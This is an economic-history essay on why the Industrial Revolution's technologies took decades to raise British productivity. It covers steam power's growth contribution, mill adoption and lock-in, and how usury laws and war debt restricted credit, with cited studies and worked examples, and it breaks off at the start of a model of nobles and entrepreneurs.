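Stationary engines supplied less than a third of steam's contribution at its peak. The rest came from transport, nearly all of it from railways. Crafts's estimates of steam's contribution to the growth of output per worker, in percentage points a year, are:

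| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s the country had about 7,000 miles of track, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30 percent of a year's national income. In 1830–50 the railways' contribution to growth was almost entirely capital deepening, because companies were laying track much faster than they were learning to use it well. In 1850–70 TFP in railways grew 3.5 percent a year. Railways then sold services worth 4 percent of national income, so this added 0.14 percentage points a year to growth, slightly more than the new capital did.

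The lag for railways was therefore fairly short, at 20 to 40 years from the first major line to the peak effect. Measured from Watt's patent, the lag to the same peak is 80 to 100 years, largely because railways did not exist for the first 60 years.

Steamships took longer because they had to carry their own fuel. A ship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, when marine engines burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour and the coal left little space for cargo. Consumption fell to 5 pounds in the early 1850s and halved again by 1870, when the longest profitable voyage was about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s steamers could profitably reach California and the Far East, partly because cheap steel made their hulls lighter. Steamships' contribution to growth rose from 0.03 percentage points a year in 1850–70 to 0.10 in 1870–1910.

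Output per worker grew 0.31 percent a year in 1800–30, and steam contributed 0.02 percentage points of that, about a fifteenth. In 1830–60 it grew 0.92 percent a year, and the table implies that steam contributed about 0.27 points. On these figures steam explains roughly two fifths of the acceleration, mostly through railways.

### Why steam power stayed expensive

The main obstacle was the cost of coal. A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century about 5, and engines of the early twentieth century about 2. A mill that ran Watt's engine 12 hours a day for 300 days a year would have burned about 20 tons of coal per horsepower, so each extra 10 shillings per ton would have added £10 per horsepower to its annual costs. *Comparative Costs and the Diffusion of Steam and Water Power,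 1800–1870* (Kitsikopoulos 2023) also treats fuel consumption and the price of coal as the main influences on an engine's running costs.

Watt's engines used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. Steam at higher pressure can do much more work per pound of coal, but only if the engine lets it expand. To do this, the engineer closes the valve partway through the stroke, and the steam in the cylinder pushes the piston the rest of the way. Richard Trevithick's high-pressure engines of about 1800 did not use expansion and released their steam straight into the air. This made them compact and cheap to install, but they burned about 25 percent more coal than Watt's, according to Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*. Cornish engineers achieved the savings, but their engines did not suit Lancashire's cotton mills. Moving from 12.5 pounds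 of coal to 5 would have saved the mill above about 12 tons per horsepower a year, worth £12 where coal cost £1 a ton but only £3 where it cost 5 shillings.

High pressure also needed boilers that could hold it safely and reliably, so Lancashire had to wait for the better boiler of the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when the new theory of heat explained why it saved fuel. By then they had been building steam engines for well over a century without knowing exactly what limited the engines. The maximum pressure in textile mills rose from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900.

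### Why mills kept their water wheels

Steam also had to compete with water power, which was cheaper. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* estimates that a Boulton & Watt engine cost £24 to £25 a year per horsepower, and that an engine by the firm's rival Fenton, Murray & Wood cost about the same. It puts the cost by the 1840s at just under £15 for compound engines, which used the same steam in two cylinders in turn. Water was still slightly cheaper, and it remained the cheapest source of power throughout the nineteenth century. Mills turned to steam once the difference became trivial, because an engine, unlike a water wheel, could stand wherever its owner wanted it.

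In the early nineteenth century, water power was abundant nearly everywhere in Britain except Greater Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry. Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion in *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British “Cottonopolis”* by combining a model of Britain's rivers with climate data, factory records and a catalogue of more than 26,000 mill sites. Counties used from less than 2 percent to 14 percent of their potential water power, according to the University of Glasgow's *Water scarcity drove steam power adoption during Industrial Revolution, new research suggests* (2024). Around Manchester, mills on the most crowded streams needed more power than the water could supply, and unusually dry weather made the shortage worse. Elsewhere, many mill owners kept their water wheels and bought steam engines to supplement them.

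These findings partly settle an older dispute. Malm (2013), in *The Origins of Fossil Capital*, rejected the view that scarce water drove the cotton industry to steam. His position seems right for most of the country but doubtful for Manchester, where so many of the mills were. Even there, the shortage was not entirely natural. *Fleeing the Flowing Commons* describes schemes of the 1820s and 1830s to build reservoirs that would have greatly increased the power of rivers in the manufacturing districts, but nobody built the largest. If those reservoirs could have supplied the mills, whatever prevented their construction sped up the switch to steam, so an obstacle to an old technology can shorten the lag for a new one.

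### Did historians miss half the engines?

The main recent challenge to Crafts concerns the horsepower figures. Kanefsky's totals rest partly on the Factory Returns, government reports that covered only textile mills until 1860. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, searched newspapers, trade directories, engine makers' registers and local tax records for every stationary engine in Suffolk, a farming county. The 1850 Return lists three engines there, with 17 horsepower in total. Bottomley found 66, with 697 horsepower, at flour mills, breweries, paper mills and drainage works. The 1870 Return, which covered most of manufacturing, gives 1,792 horsepower, while Bottomley found 5,186.

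Bottomley then estimated that the whole United Kingdom had about 3.3 million horsepower of stationary steam capacity in 1870, 60 percent more than Kanefsky's figure. This estimate is less reliable than the count itself because Bottomley assumed that inspectors missed about half the steam power in manufacturing everywhere, as they did in Suffolk. A large Lancashire cotton mill was surely harder to overlook than a country brewery, although the inspectors also missed several Suffolk silk mills that the law had covered since 1833. But Bottomley left out portable engines, which were common on farms, and made cautious assumptions throughout, both of which tend to lower the estimate.

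Accepting the revision in full would strengthen the case that steam's contribution peaked late. Horsepower in use in 1870 would be 46 percent higher than Crafts assumed. If the 1850 figure is too low by the same proportion, stationary engines contributed about 0.18 percentage points a year in 1850–70, rather than 0.12. The revision changes the estimates for the period before 1830 much less, since Suffolk had only 16 known engines as late as 1837.

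Steam power in Suffolk then doubled every six or seven years until 1870. The boom began before high-pressure engines were common, which counts against part of Crafts's explanation. Bottomley links the boom to better coastal shipping, which made coal cheaper in a county that had none of its own. Where coal was expensive, cheaper freight could do as much as a better boiler to make an engine profitable.

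### Work that only steam could do

Bottomley also objects that the usual calculations treat steam as a cheaper substitute for water and wind. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann, for instance, calculated that replacing every steam engine in Britain in 1800 would have cost only 0.2 percent of national income. But steam had no substitute for some work. From 1875 London pumped its sewage with engines totalling 2,528 horsepower, while a good water wheel gave about 40. The city would have needed more than sixty wheels, and its small rivers probably had no site for even one of that size. When the market town of Bury St Edmunds considered a water supply in 1858, its advisers thought it "utterly impossible to raise water into the town by hydraulic power", and the town bought a steam engine of about 8 horsepower.

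The objection applies more directly to von Tunzelmann than to Crafts, who compared new steam engines with older ones and so didn't need to assume that a wheel could replace either. But Crafts's method still values power at what it cost the user, and a town that could pump its sewage in no other way gained far more than the price of the engine. Bottomley's examples date from the 1840s or later. Before then, the most important case was probably mining. Newcomen's engines already dominated the draining of coal mines before Watt's reached the market (Kitsikopoulos 2023, *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800*). Growth accounting values a pumping engine at its cost and leaves out the value of any coal that would have stayed underground without it.

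Crafts's calculation also leaves out spillovers, which Crafts thought were negligible before 1850 because inventors had designed all the major textile machines for other sources of power, and because Manchester and Birmingham had already grown large with the help of canals. Spillovers may have been considerable later. The Corliss engine, which first reached Britain in 1861, ran more smoothly and used less fuel, which made larger factories more efficient, and steamships let countries specialise more. Including these gains would probably move even more of steam's effect into the second half of the century.

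The sum also cannot show how fast Britain would have grown without steam. Fogel's method, which counts only the second term, gives steam about 0.001 percentage points a year in 1800–30, 0.04 in 1830–50 and 0.21 in 1850–70. This halves steam's contribution in the peak period, but most of it still comes after 1850. These figures may understate steam's effect, because some other investments would have lost their purpose without railways.

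### How much of the lag is left for frictions?

Cost can explain why steam spread slowly until about 1840, without any appeal to frictions. Steam power in Manchester was no cheaper in 1830 than in 1800, and a mill owner with a good river had no reason to give up water power. The period up to 1840 makes up about 70 of the 80 to 100 years between Watt's patent and steam's peak effect. The patent may have kept engines expensive until it expired in 1800, but it cannot directly explain why costs stayed flat for the next thirty years.

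Average costs may still hide owners for whom an engine would have paid but who lacked the money or the will to buy one. Suppose such obstacles kept half of all worthwhile engines out of use, so that without them Britain would have had 330,000 steam horsepower in 1830. The engines' share of income would then have been about 0.8 percent, and horsepower per worker would have grown about 6.2 percent a year from 1800:

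$$0.008 \times 6.2 \approx 0.05 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

If Britain had had twice as many steam engines in 1830, output per worker would have grown about 0.34 percent a year instead of 0.31. The same calculation applies if historians have missed half the engines in use that year. Frictions could matter much more after 1840, when steam power was becoming cheap and each delayed engine or railway meant a greater loss of output.

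## Why did mills take decades to adopt new machines and use them well?

British cotton spinners adopted the spinning jenny within about 25 years of its invention, but mill owners took until about 1830 to work out how to build and run a good factory. How fast a machine spread depended largely on whether it saved more in wages than it cost. Learning to use the machines well took longer because nobody had run such factories before. Steam power also spread more slowly where mill owners had already paid for dams and water wheels.

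### Did the spinning jenny pay?

In the eighteenth century a spinning wheel cost about one shilling and a 24-spindle jenny about 70 shillings. One woman worked either machine, so the jenny needed about 70 times as much equipment per spinner. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, Allen (2007) argues that buying a jenny was profitable in Britain but not in France or India. He concludes that high wages explain both why British spinners used the jenny and why Hargreaves, an illiterate weaver, found a backer to pay for several years of work on it.

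To compare countries, Allen set wages against the yearly cost of owning equipment:

$$r = P_K\,(i + d)$$

Here $P_K$ is the price of the equipment, $i$ is the interest rate and $d$ is the fraction of its value lost to wear each year, which Allen put at 5 percent. If the interest rate is also 5 percent, a 70-shilling jenny costs 7 shillings a year. At the end of the Middle Ages, the ratio of wages to the annual cost of equipment was about the same in England and France. After 1600 it rose in England and fell in France, and by the eighteenth century it was up to two and a half times as high in England as in France.

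Suppose an English woman spins 100 days a year for 6¼ pence a day, and a jenny lets her do the same work in a third of the time. She saves 67 days a year, worth about 35 shillings, and recovers the price of the jenny in two years. If a jenny costs two and a half times as much in France, relative to wages, a French spinner needs five years, and much less of her savings is left to cover interest and repairs.

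This example assumes, as Allen did, that the spinner makes as much yarn as before in fewer days. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, objected to that assumption. If she instead works 100 days on the jenny and sells three times as much yarn at the old price, she gains 200 days' pay rather than 67, and even the French spinner recovers her money in under two years. Allen replied that spinners wanted a certain level of consumption and would have worked less once they reached it. That is hard to believe of people as poor as most hand spinners. But the price of yarn would have fallen as jennies spread, so the real gain was probably less than 200 days' pay.

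Historians also disagree about how much hand spinners earned. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, collected earnings records and found that spinners were badly paid, even compared with other working women. Allen had earlier put spinners' earnings at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, a peak that coincided with the spinning inventions, but he later dropped the figure. Humphries and Schneider add that merchants usually paid by the pound of yarn, so a merchant had no reason to care whether a pound took one day or two. The price per pound was the merchants' reason to mechanise, and Humphries and Schneider found no rise in it that could explain the jenny. Suffolk merchants met every year to agree on the rate, which would have helped keep it down.

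In *Spinning their wheels* (2020), Allen answered that these records are of little use for judging the incentive to mechanise. He objected, among other things, that many of the output figures came from workhouses and charity schools, whose spinners were unusually slow. Humphries and Schneider reply that these places pushed their spinners to work hard. One parish contract required 12-hour days in summer, and spinning schools often gave prizes for output.

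Humphries and Schneider have seriously weakened the claim that rising pay prompted the invention of the jenny in the 1760s. They have weakened the comparison with France less, because a British spinner could be poor and still cost more than a French one, relative to the price of a machine. Settling that point would require records of what French merchants actually paid. Allen relied partly on the English traveller Arthur Young, who reported in the late 1780s that a French spinner earned 9 sous a day and an English one the equivalent of 12½.

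Allen's argument explains why France lagged behind Britain better than it explains any lag within Britain, where the jenny spread quickly. The first jennies had 12 spindles, and 24 soon became standard. By 1790, larger jennies in workshops, typically with 80 spindles, had driven out the small ones that women used at home.

### When the men went to war

Farm machines provide a better test of whether expensive labour sped up adoption within Britain. In *Fighting for Growth*, Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2026) studied the wars against France of 1793 to 1815, when more than 10 percent of British men served in the army or navy. Some places sent many more men than others. If scarce labour makes machines worth buying, farms in those places should have bought more labour-saving machines, but not more machines of other kinds.

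They divided England and Wales into about 2,600 areas of equal size and used military records to trace where recruits came from. They searched for machines in newspaper advertisements for farm sales between 1790 and 1830, which often listed the equipment sold with the farm. They found 3,878 machines that replaced workers, mostly for threshing (separating grain from straw). Threshing took up about half of all farm labour between November and March, and a witness in Buckinghamshire said that a machine did in two months what had taken men ten months. Another 997 machines did work that farms had not done before, such as cutting turnips for animal feed.

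Areas that lost more men to recruitment had more labour-saving machines. In the 2022 version of the paper, Voth and colleagues report that when recruitment was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ), the number of labour-saving machines was higher by about 0.2 standard deviations. The link weakens but remains clear when they allow for differences in population, farming and the number of advertisements. For turnip cutters and similar machines, it mostly disappears.

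This pattern alone can't establish the cause, because machines may have put labourers out of work and driven them to enlist. To address this, Voth and colleagues looked only at areas within 15 kilometres of the coast and compared those near deep water with those farther from it. Navy captains had to find their own crews and often took men by force. The largest warships anchored in about 15 metres of water and sent small boats ashore, so they could reach some stretches of coast much more easily than others. Apart from its effect on recruitment, the depth of the water should have had little influence on whether a farmer bought a threshing machine.

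For example, the Norfolk farming districts of Smithdon and Clackclose lie 32 kilometres apart and had similar soil, populations and jobs. Smithdon is 2.4 kilometres from deep water and Clackclose is 39. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose. The advertisements listed 14 labour-saving machines on Smithdon's farms and 7 on Clackclose's.

Across the whole coastal sample, one standard deviation more naval recruitment led to between 0.57 and 0.92 standard deviations more labour-saving machines. Caprettini, in *Where have all the workers gone?*, describes this as one extra machine for each doubling of recruitment, which is large because the advertisements contain only about 1.5 such machines per area on average. The estimate is several times bigger than the simple comparison gives. Voth and colleagues attribute the gap to missing records, which would make the simple comparison too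 low. They had crew lists for only about a third of the navy's ships, and less than a third of the entries named a place they could locate. Their explanation is reasonable, but the size of the effect remains much less certain than its direction.

Scarce labour seems to have had more effect where people could build and repair machines. The link between recruitment and labour-saving machines was markedly stronger in places where at least two young men had trained in a mechanical trade before the war. In *Escaping Labor Scarcity* (2025), Bergeaud, Chaniot and Malgouyres found a similar response to scarce labour in France, where areas with more deaths in the First World War had faster wage growth and adopted more farm machines.

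Some of the lag in British farming therefore came from cheap labour. Threshing machines existed before the war, but southern farmers had little reason to buy them while they could hire men cheaply. Nobody has shown that this effect was as large in cotton mills. Mill owners also had a problem that farmers largely escaped, because a water frame or a large mule required a new kind of building and workers who would come to it, while a farmer could put a threshing machine in a barn.

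### Learning to run a factory

Allen wrote in 2009 that the cotton mill "had to be invented". Builders had to make the floors wide enough for one spinner to work two mules in turn. They needed gears and shafts to carry power to every storey, and Britain had only a handful of millwrights with the experience to install them. The machines shook the walls, so builders tied the beams to the masonry with iron rods. Spinners needed good light, but gas lamps could set fire to the cotton dust. Owners kept copying Arkwright's pattern even though they knew that mills built on it had poor ventilation.

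Mills also had trouble deciding how to pay workers. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but in a mill each worker's output depended on the speed of the whole production line. Paying for time worked avoided this problem but gave workers little reason to try hard unless somebody watched them. Some mills paid whole teams, and others hired entire families. The economic historian Michael Huberman estimated that cotton spinning took two generations to develop good ways of managing labour. Around 1830, British mills settled on efficiency wages, which are higher than the going rate so that workers have more to lose if they are fired. The historian Sidney Pollard also dated the standard design of a cotton mill to about 1830, some sixty years after Arkwright's patent.

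French records give the best measure of how much this learning mattered. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, compared a government survey of 340 mechanised cotton mills in 1806 with a census of 528 around 1840. They did the same for metallurgy and paper-making, which also adopted new methods: ironworks replaced charcoal with coal, and paper mills began to form their sheets by machine. Cotton spinners had to learn factory work from the beginning, but the other two industries had worked in large plants for centuries because they needed furnaces or water power, and owners could add the new equipment without redesigning everything around it.

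| | Cotton spinning | Metallurgy | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1806–40 | 1811–40 | 1794–1840 |
| Reported rise in output per worker | 82% | 68% | 33% |
| The same rise, as a multiple | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Plants that survived to about 1840 | 5% | 38% | 12% |

The reported percentages are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases, so the third row converts them. Output per worker in a typical French cotton mill more than doubled between 1806 and 1840, after the mill owners had already mechanised. Anyone who measured the benefit of spinning machines in 1806 would have missed this later gain. The averages are rough because Juhász and colleagues had to estimate the value of output in the early surveys and adjust it with a general price index.

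In cotton, output per worker grew fastest among the least productive mills, whereas in metallurgy and paper good and bad plants improved by similar amounts. Cotton mills at the 10th percentile improved by 3.9 percent a year, compared with 1.0 percent at the 90th. A mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th in 1806, but only 3.2 times as much by 1840. If the progress of the best mills shows what better machines could do, machines account for roughly two fifths of the average growth of 2.4 percent a year, and the rest came from the disappearance of very bad mills.

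Few of those mills improved; most closed, and better ones opened. Only 5 percent of the 1806 mills were still running around 1840, and many of their buildings never housed a cotton mill again. Of the places with exactly one cotton mill in 1806, only 13 percent had any by 1840, while more than half of the places with a single ironworks still had one. Mill owners could retrain workers or replace machines, but they could not easily change the shape of a building.

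In 1806 new mills were also more productive. The younger half, no more than about three years old, had output per worker 58 percent higher than the older half. The gap hardly changed when Juhász and colleagues allowed for the type of machine, so newer equipment can't explain it. If the main difficulty had been learning to operate the machines, older mills should have done better because they had more practice. By 1840 younger mills were no longer more productive. Mills near a highly productive mill were also more productive in 1806. This pattern had nearly vanished by 1840, which suggests that owners had learned from their neighbours.

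The most direct evidence comes from the mill buildings. Juhász and colleagues found the dimensions of 59 French mills. Those built before 1820 had up to seven storeys and ranged in shape from long and thin to square. Later mills mostly had about three storeys and were about twice as long as they were wide. Mills closer to this later design were also more likely to survive until the 1840 census. The evidence is suggestive at best because the sample is so small, and records of large mills are more likely to have survived. The worst designs probably left fewer records, which should make the early mills look more alike than they were.

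The pattern persists when Juhász and colleagues drop every plant with fewer than ten workers, and again when they drop every mill that used jennies. It therefore doesn't depend on small workshops with hand-turned jennies, which were bound to disappear, though some of the weak mills of 1806 may have been of this kind. The pattern also persists within regions, so the wartime blockade of British goods is unlikely to have caused it, because the blockade affected whole regions in much the same way. Juhász and colleagues observed how the mills performed and a little about how owners designed them, but almost nothing about how managers ran them, so they infer the importance of organisation partly by ruling out other explanations.

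This kind of learning can also delay adoption. The first owners lost money on their mistakes, while later ones could learn from those mistakes and build something better, so owners had a good reason to wait. If enough owners wait, there are fewer mistakes to learn from and everyone learns more slowly.

These numbers come from French mills, and Britain's may have been different. French mill owners had fewer good examples to follow, because Britain banned the export of machinery until 1843 and tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating. The British also did not begin to publish manuals on running a mill until the 1830s. British owners could visit successful mills nearby and hire the people who had built them, but they had to solve the problems before anyone else had. The French results are probably a better guide to the kind of waste in early British mills than to the amount.

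Around 1780 the delay was technological, because nobody yet knew how to build a good cotton mill. By 1830 people did know, so a mill owner's lack of knowledge was a friction that manuals and experienced managers could reduce.

### Locked into water power

Lock-in can slow the spread of a technology even when owners know how to use it. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Gaining Steam*, studied lock-in among American flour mills and sawmills, using about 80,000 records from the manufacturing censuses of 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. Steam and water power both turned the machinery in these mills, so an owner could switch from one to the other without redesigning the work. The need to reorganise therefore explains little of the delay.

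New mills were about four times as likely to use steam as existing water-powered mills. At the start of the period, 29 percent of new mills used steam, against 8 percent of existing mills that had used water ten years earlier. By the end, the figures were about 47 and 12 percent. Hornbeck and colleagues used census records to fit a model in which owners decide when to open, close or change their source of power. They estimated that switching to steam cost an existing mill about two months' revenue. About 90 percent of this was money already spent on water works, such as wheels and dams, which the owner could hardly sell because they were attached to the mill.

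Money already spent on old equipment can reasonably affect an owner's decision to buy new machines. Owners building a new mill have to buy some source of power, so they compare the price of an engine with the price of a water wheel. Owners who already have a working wheel compare the full price of an engine with spending nothing.

Suppose a water wheel costs $800 to install and $100 a year to maintain, while a steam engine costs $1,000 to install and $300 a year to maintain. Grinding a barrel of flour costs $1 with water and 91 cents with steam. These prices are invented, but the threefold difference in yearly fixed costs and the 9 percent saving per barrel match the model's estimates. With steam, a new mill that expects to grind 1,500 barrels a year would save $135 a year on grinding but spend $200 more on maintenance, so it buys a wheel.

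Ten years later business has grown to 3,000 barrels, and steam would now save $270 a year on grinding, or $70 after the extra upkeep. A new mill of that size would buy an engine, because it costs only $200 more than a wheel and the savings cover the difference in about three years. The existing mill would have to spend the whole $1,000 and wait 14 years to recover it, so it keeps its wheel. Meanwhile other small mills have opened with wheels, and some of them will grow and face the same choice.

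Hornbeck and colleagues call this recurring lock-in. It explains why steam spread slowly even though American mills often opened and closed. Only 2 percent of the mills working in 1880 had existed in 1850, so a few old mills that kept using water can't have caused the delay. A falling price of engines produces the same result, because an owner who sensibly chose water in 1855 might have chosen steam if the mill had opened in 1865. Owners can foresee this and still choose water, since it is the better choice for a small mill when it opens.

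In the model, steam would have reached 30 percent of mills in 1854 if owners could have switched without any loss, and in 1877 if switching had been impossible. The actual path ran roughly halfway between, so lock-in delayed steam by less than the 23 years between those dates. In 1850, about a third of the mills that would have chosen steam if they were starting afresh were still using water.

Lock-in slows adoption only when the new technology has high fixed costs. Hornbeck and colleagues tested this by simulating two technologies, each of which half of all mills would eventually use. The one with high fixed costs and low running costs, like steam, took 16 years to come close to that level. The one with low fixed costs and high running costs did so in the first year, although switching was just as costly for existing mills. Small new firms start with whichever technology is cheap to install.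 If that is the old one, each generation of entrants adds firms that will later find it costly to switch. A new technology that is cheap to install spreads with each generation, and the entrants that grow are already using it.

Slow adoption isn't necessarily wasteful, because scrapping a working water wheel also has a cost. Hornbeck and colleagues think American mills adopted steam too slowly because each mill that used it made steam more productive for its neighbours, for example by adding to local know-how. They infer this from counties with weak rivers, where milling grew about twice as much between 1850 and 1880 as their model predicts without such benefits. In the model, helping owners get rid of their water works in 1850 brings gains worth about 11 percent of the mills' output, but the gains are smaller than the cost if these benefits are left out. The evidence that slow adoption was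 wasteful therefore depends on a benefit that nobody observed directly, and any other advantage those counties had could also explain their extra growth.

These American findings apply only partly to Britain. Flour and timber were expensive to move, so American mills sold locally and small ones could survive. British cotton mills sold worldwide, so inefficient ones had less protection from competitors. In the American estimates, the extra costs of steam were mostly fixed, whereas the largest running cost of a British engine was coal, which rose with the amount of power used. British owners with good rivers could also add an engine and keep the water wheel, while only about 1 percent of the American mills used both.

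Before 1840, water wheels were usually cheaper than steam engines in Britain even for new mills, so lock-in can explain little of steam's slow start there. Lock-in could have mattered more in the following decades, when engines became cheap enough for new mills to prefer them. Steam spread early around Manchester, where water was short. This fits the American pattern, but it would have happened without lock-in because water power was the worse option there.

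Credit was probably a minor problem for American millers who were already in business. In the American estimates, all the obstacles to switching other than the loss of the old water works, including rebuilding, borrowing and habit, together cost an existing mill only about 1.4 percent of a year's sales. The estimate does not cover people who could not borrow enough to open a mill.

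## Did a shortage of finance hold British industry back?

A shortage of finance probably slowed British industry, though nobody has measured the delay well. Savings were plentiful enough for the government to increase its debt from 5 percent of GDP in 1692 to more than 200 percent in 1815, mostly to pay for wars. Meanwhile, cotton manufacturers and ironmasters relied on their own profits and on loans from friends and family. The law was one reason so little of the country's savings reached industry.

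### Three laws

Usury laws capped the interest on private loans at 6 percent from 1660 and 5 percent from 1714. A lender who charged more could forfeit three times the loan and the interest. In 1833 Parliament exempted bills of exchange, the short-term promises to pay that merchants used, and in 1854 it abolished the cap.

A ceiling on interest rates can make lending to risky borrowers less profitable than buying government bonds. Suppose the bonds pay 3.5 percent, and one mill owner in fifty goes bankrupt each year and repays nothing. A bank that lends £100 to each of fifty mill owners at 5 percent gets back £5,145 after a year, while the same money in bonds would return £5,175. At 6 percent, the loans would return £5,194, more than the bonds. Real mills may have been much riskier. The French cotton mills of 1806 closed at a rate of roughly 8 percent a year, although some of their owners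 presumably paid their debts.

The second law limited banks in England to six partners, which kept them small. Around 1800, the average country bank (one outside London) had about £10,000 of capital, according to *Banking and Industrialization* (Heblich and Trew, 2019). A single loan for a £1,200 steam engine would have put about an eighth of that at risk. Parliament did not allow larger banks with many shareholders until 1826.

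The third was the Bubble Act of 1720, the year South Sea Company shares boomed and crashed. Under the Act, a new company needed official authority, such as a royal charter, to sell shares, and ordinary manufacturers had little hope of getting it. Parliament repealed the Act in 1825. *Debt into Growth* (Ventura and Voth, 2015) also lists a rule against bank loans of more than six months. That rule can't have bound every lender, since half the loans made by Hoare's, a London bank, lasted 281 days or more.

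### What Hoare's Bank did in 1714

Temin and Voth (2008), in *Interest Rate Restrictions in a Natural Experiment*, used the cut of 1714 to find out what the ceiling did. They collected 877 loans from the ledgers of Hoare's, which began as a goldsmith's business and still operates in Fleet Street. Of the 671 loans that carried interest, Hoare's made 92 percent at the legal maximum. The usual rate fell from 6 percent to 5 when the law changed, so the bank seems to have obeyed it. Its other terms changed too:

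| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan | £640 | £1,259 |
| Lending backed by collateral, by value | 10.5% (1710–14) | 67.5% (1715–24) |
| Loans made to women, by number | 12% | 5% |

In the 1690s three quarters of Hoare's lending had been backed by collateral, which is property that the lender can take if the borrower doesn't repay. The bank had gradually learned to lend without it, and the cut undid about fifteen years of that progress.

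These changes make sense for a bank that suddenly earns less on every loan. Checking a borrower costs about the same for £50 as for £5,000, so small loans become unprofitable first. The bank also has less margin to cover losses, so it prefers safe customers. Borrowers prominent enough to appear in the standard biographical dictionary or the lists of the peerage had always received larger loans, and after 1714 their advantage grew by about £1,000. In a companion study, *Private borrowing during the financial revolution*, Temin and Voth concluded that bank credit in this period was cheap but not widely available.

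The timing could be a coincidence. Sir Richard Hoare, who ran the bank, had become Lord Mayor of London in 1712 and may have met more aristocrats as a result. Temin and Voth reply that his rise was gradual while the bank's lending changed abruptly, and that he died in 1718. They offer strong evidence that the ceiling changed this bank's behaviour, but much weaker evidence about mills, because Hoare's lent mainly to the rich and hardly any mills existed in 1714.

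### Why interest rates can hide a shortage

Government borrowing may take savings that would otherwise have gone into private investment, an effect economists call crowding out. They usually look for it in interest rates, because private borrowers competing with the government for scarce money should have to pay higher rates. Several historians found that British private rates barely rose during the eighteenth-century wars and concluded that there was little crowding out.

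This test fails if the interest rate is already at its legal maximum. Suppose a bank has £1,000 to lend and its customers want to borrow £1,500 at the legal maximum of 5 percent. A war begins, and depositors withdraw £400 to buy government bonds. The bank now lends £600 at the same rate and turns away people who would have paid 10 percent. Private investment has fallen, but the interest rate hasn't changed. Economists call it credit rationing when lenders limit whom they lend to, or how much, instead of charging more.

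Lenders might have rationed credit even without the usury law, because a bank that raises its rate tends to lose careful borrowers and keep reckless ones. Adam Smith defended the legal ceiling on these grounds in 1776, arguing that if it were set at 8 or 10 percent, most loans would go to spendthrifts and promoters of risky schemes.

Temin and Voth (2005), in *Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution*, therefore used Hoare's balance sheets from 1702 to 1862 to measure its lending. Lending was about 5 percent below its long-run trend in wartime and 4 percent above it in peacetime. During the Seven Years' War (1756–63) the bank told one client that "instead of lending out money, we have called it in". When government debt rose 10 percent above its trend, Hoare's lending fell by 2 to 3.4 percent in the simplest estimates. In estimates that let the effect build up over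 time, an 8 percent rise in debt reduced lending by 3 percent in the first year and 5.5 percent in the third.

Industrial output also differed between war and peace. In war years when Hoare's lending was below trend, industrial output was 6 percent below its trend, compared with nearly 4 percent above trend in war years when lending held up. Scarce credit may have caused the difference, but the worst wars also disrupted trade, which could have hurt both factories and banks.

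Gregory Clark's evidence suggests that war borrowing did not make capital scarce. Clark collected the returns that charities earned on land and on rent charges (fixed yearly payments secured on land). Usury laws did not cover these returns, so they should have risen during the wars if capital had become scarce, but they didn't. Temin and Voth object that the returns did not come from financial markets. That is true, but an investor could still choose between land and bonds. Some of the money for the wars also came from abroad, especially from the Dutch, which would have reduced the pressure on British borrowers. Most likely, war borrowing made it harder for bank customers in London to borrow, and had a weaker effect elsewhere.

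### What did the war debt do to growth?

The economist Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1984 that the debt severely slowed growth. He assumed that every pound the government borrowed took a pound away from private investment. From this, he calculated that without the wars against France, real income would have grown about 1.5 percentage points a year faster, or at roughly twice its actual rate.

The effect looks too large. If it came entirely through capital, which has a weight of 0.35 in growth accounting, the capital stock would have had to grow more than 4 percentage points a year faster. Harley put its actual growth at 1.7 percent a year between 1801 and 1831. Ventura and Voth put government deficits at an average of 2.4 percent of output between 1700 and 1850, while private investment was about 8 to 12 percent. Even if every pound the government borrowed had displaced a pound of private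 investment, investment would have been only about a fifth lower on average, though much lower during the largest wars.

Robert Barro argued in 1987 that the debt made no difference. If the government borrows £100 from the public instead of taxing them £100, he argued, taxpayers realise that they will owe an extra £5 a year in interest forever, so they save the £100 to cover it. Total saving rises by as much as the government borrows, and private investment stays the same. This argument assumes that taxpayers have a lot of foresight, and that the people who bought the bonds would otherwise have lent to whoever offered the best return. The ledgers of Hoare's bank suggest that credit didn't work that way.

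Ventura and Voth argue that government debt sped up industrialisation. The nobility owned most of the country's wealth and invested it mainly in land, where it earned very little. Enclosure, which turned shared farmland into private fields, returned an average of 0.6 percent a year after costs between 1600 and 1830, by one of Clark's estimates. Government bonds paid more and were easier to sell. Ventura and Voth argue that as nobles moved into bonds, the nobles hired fewer people to improve their estates, so wages fell and mill owners' profits rose, and the mill owners used those profits to build more mills.

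### A model of mills without lenders

The argument depends on a model with three groups. Workers save nothing. Nobles own all the land and, at first, nearly all the capital. Entrepreneurs own a tiny amount of capital but know how to use the new technology. Nobles and entrepreneurs save the same fraction of their income, $\beta$. Land and labour are fixed, so output depends only on the stock of capital.

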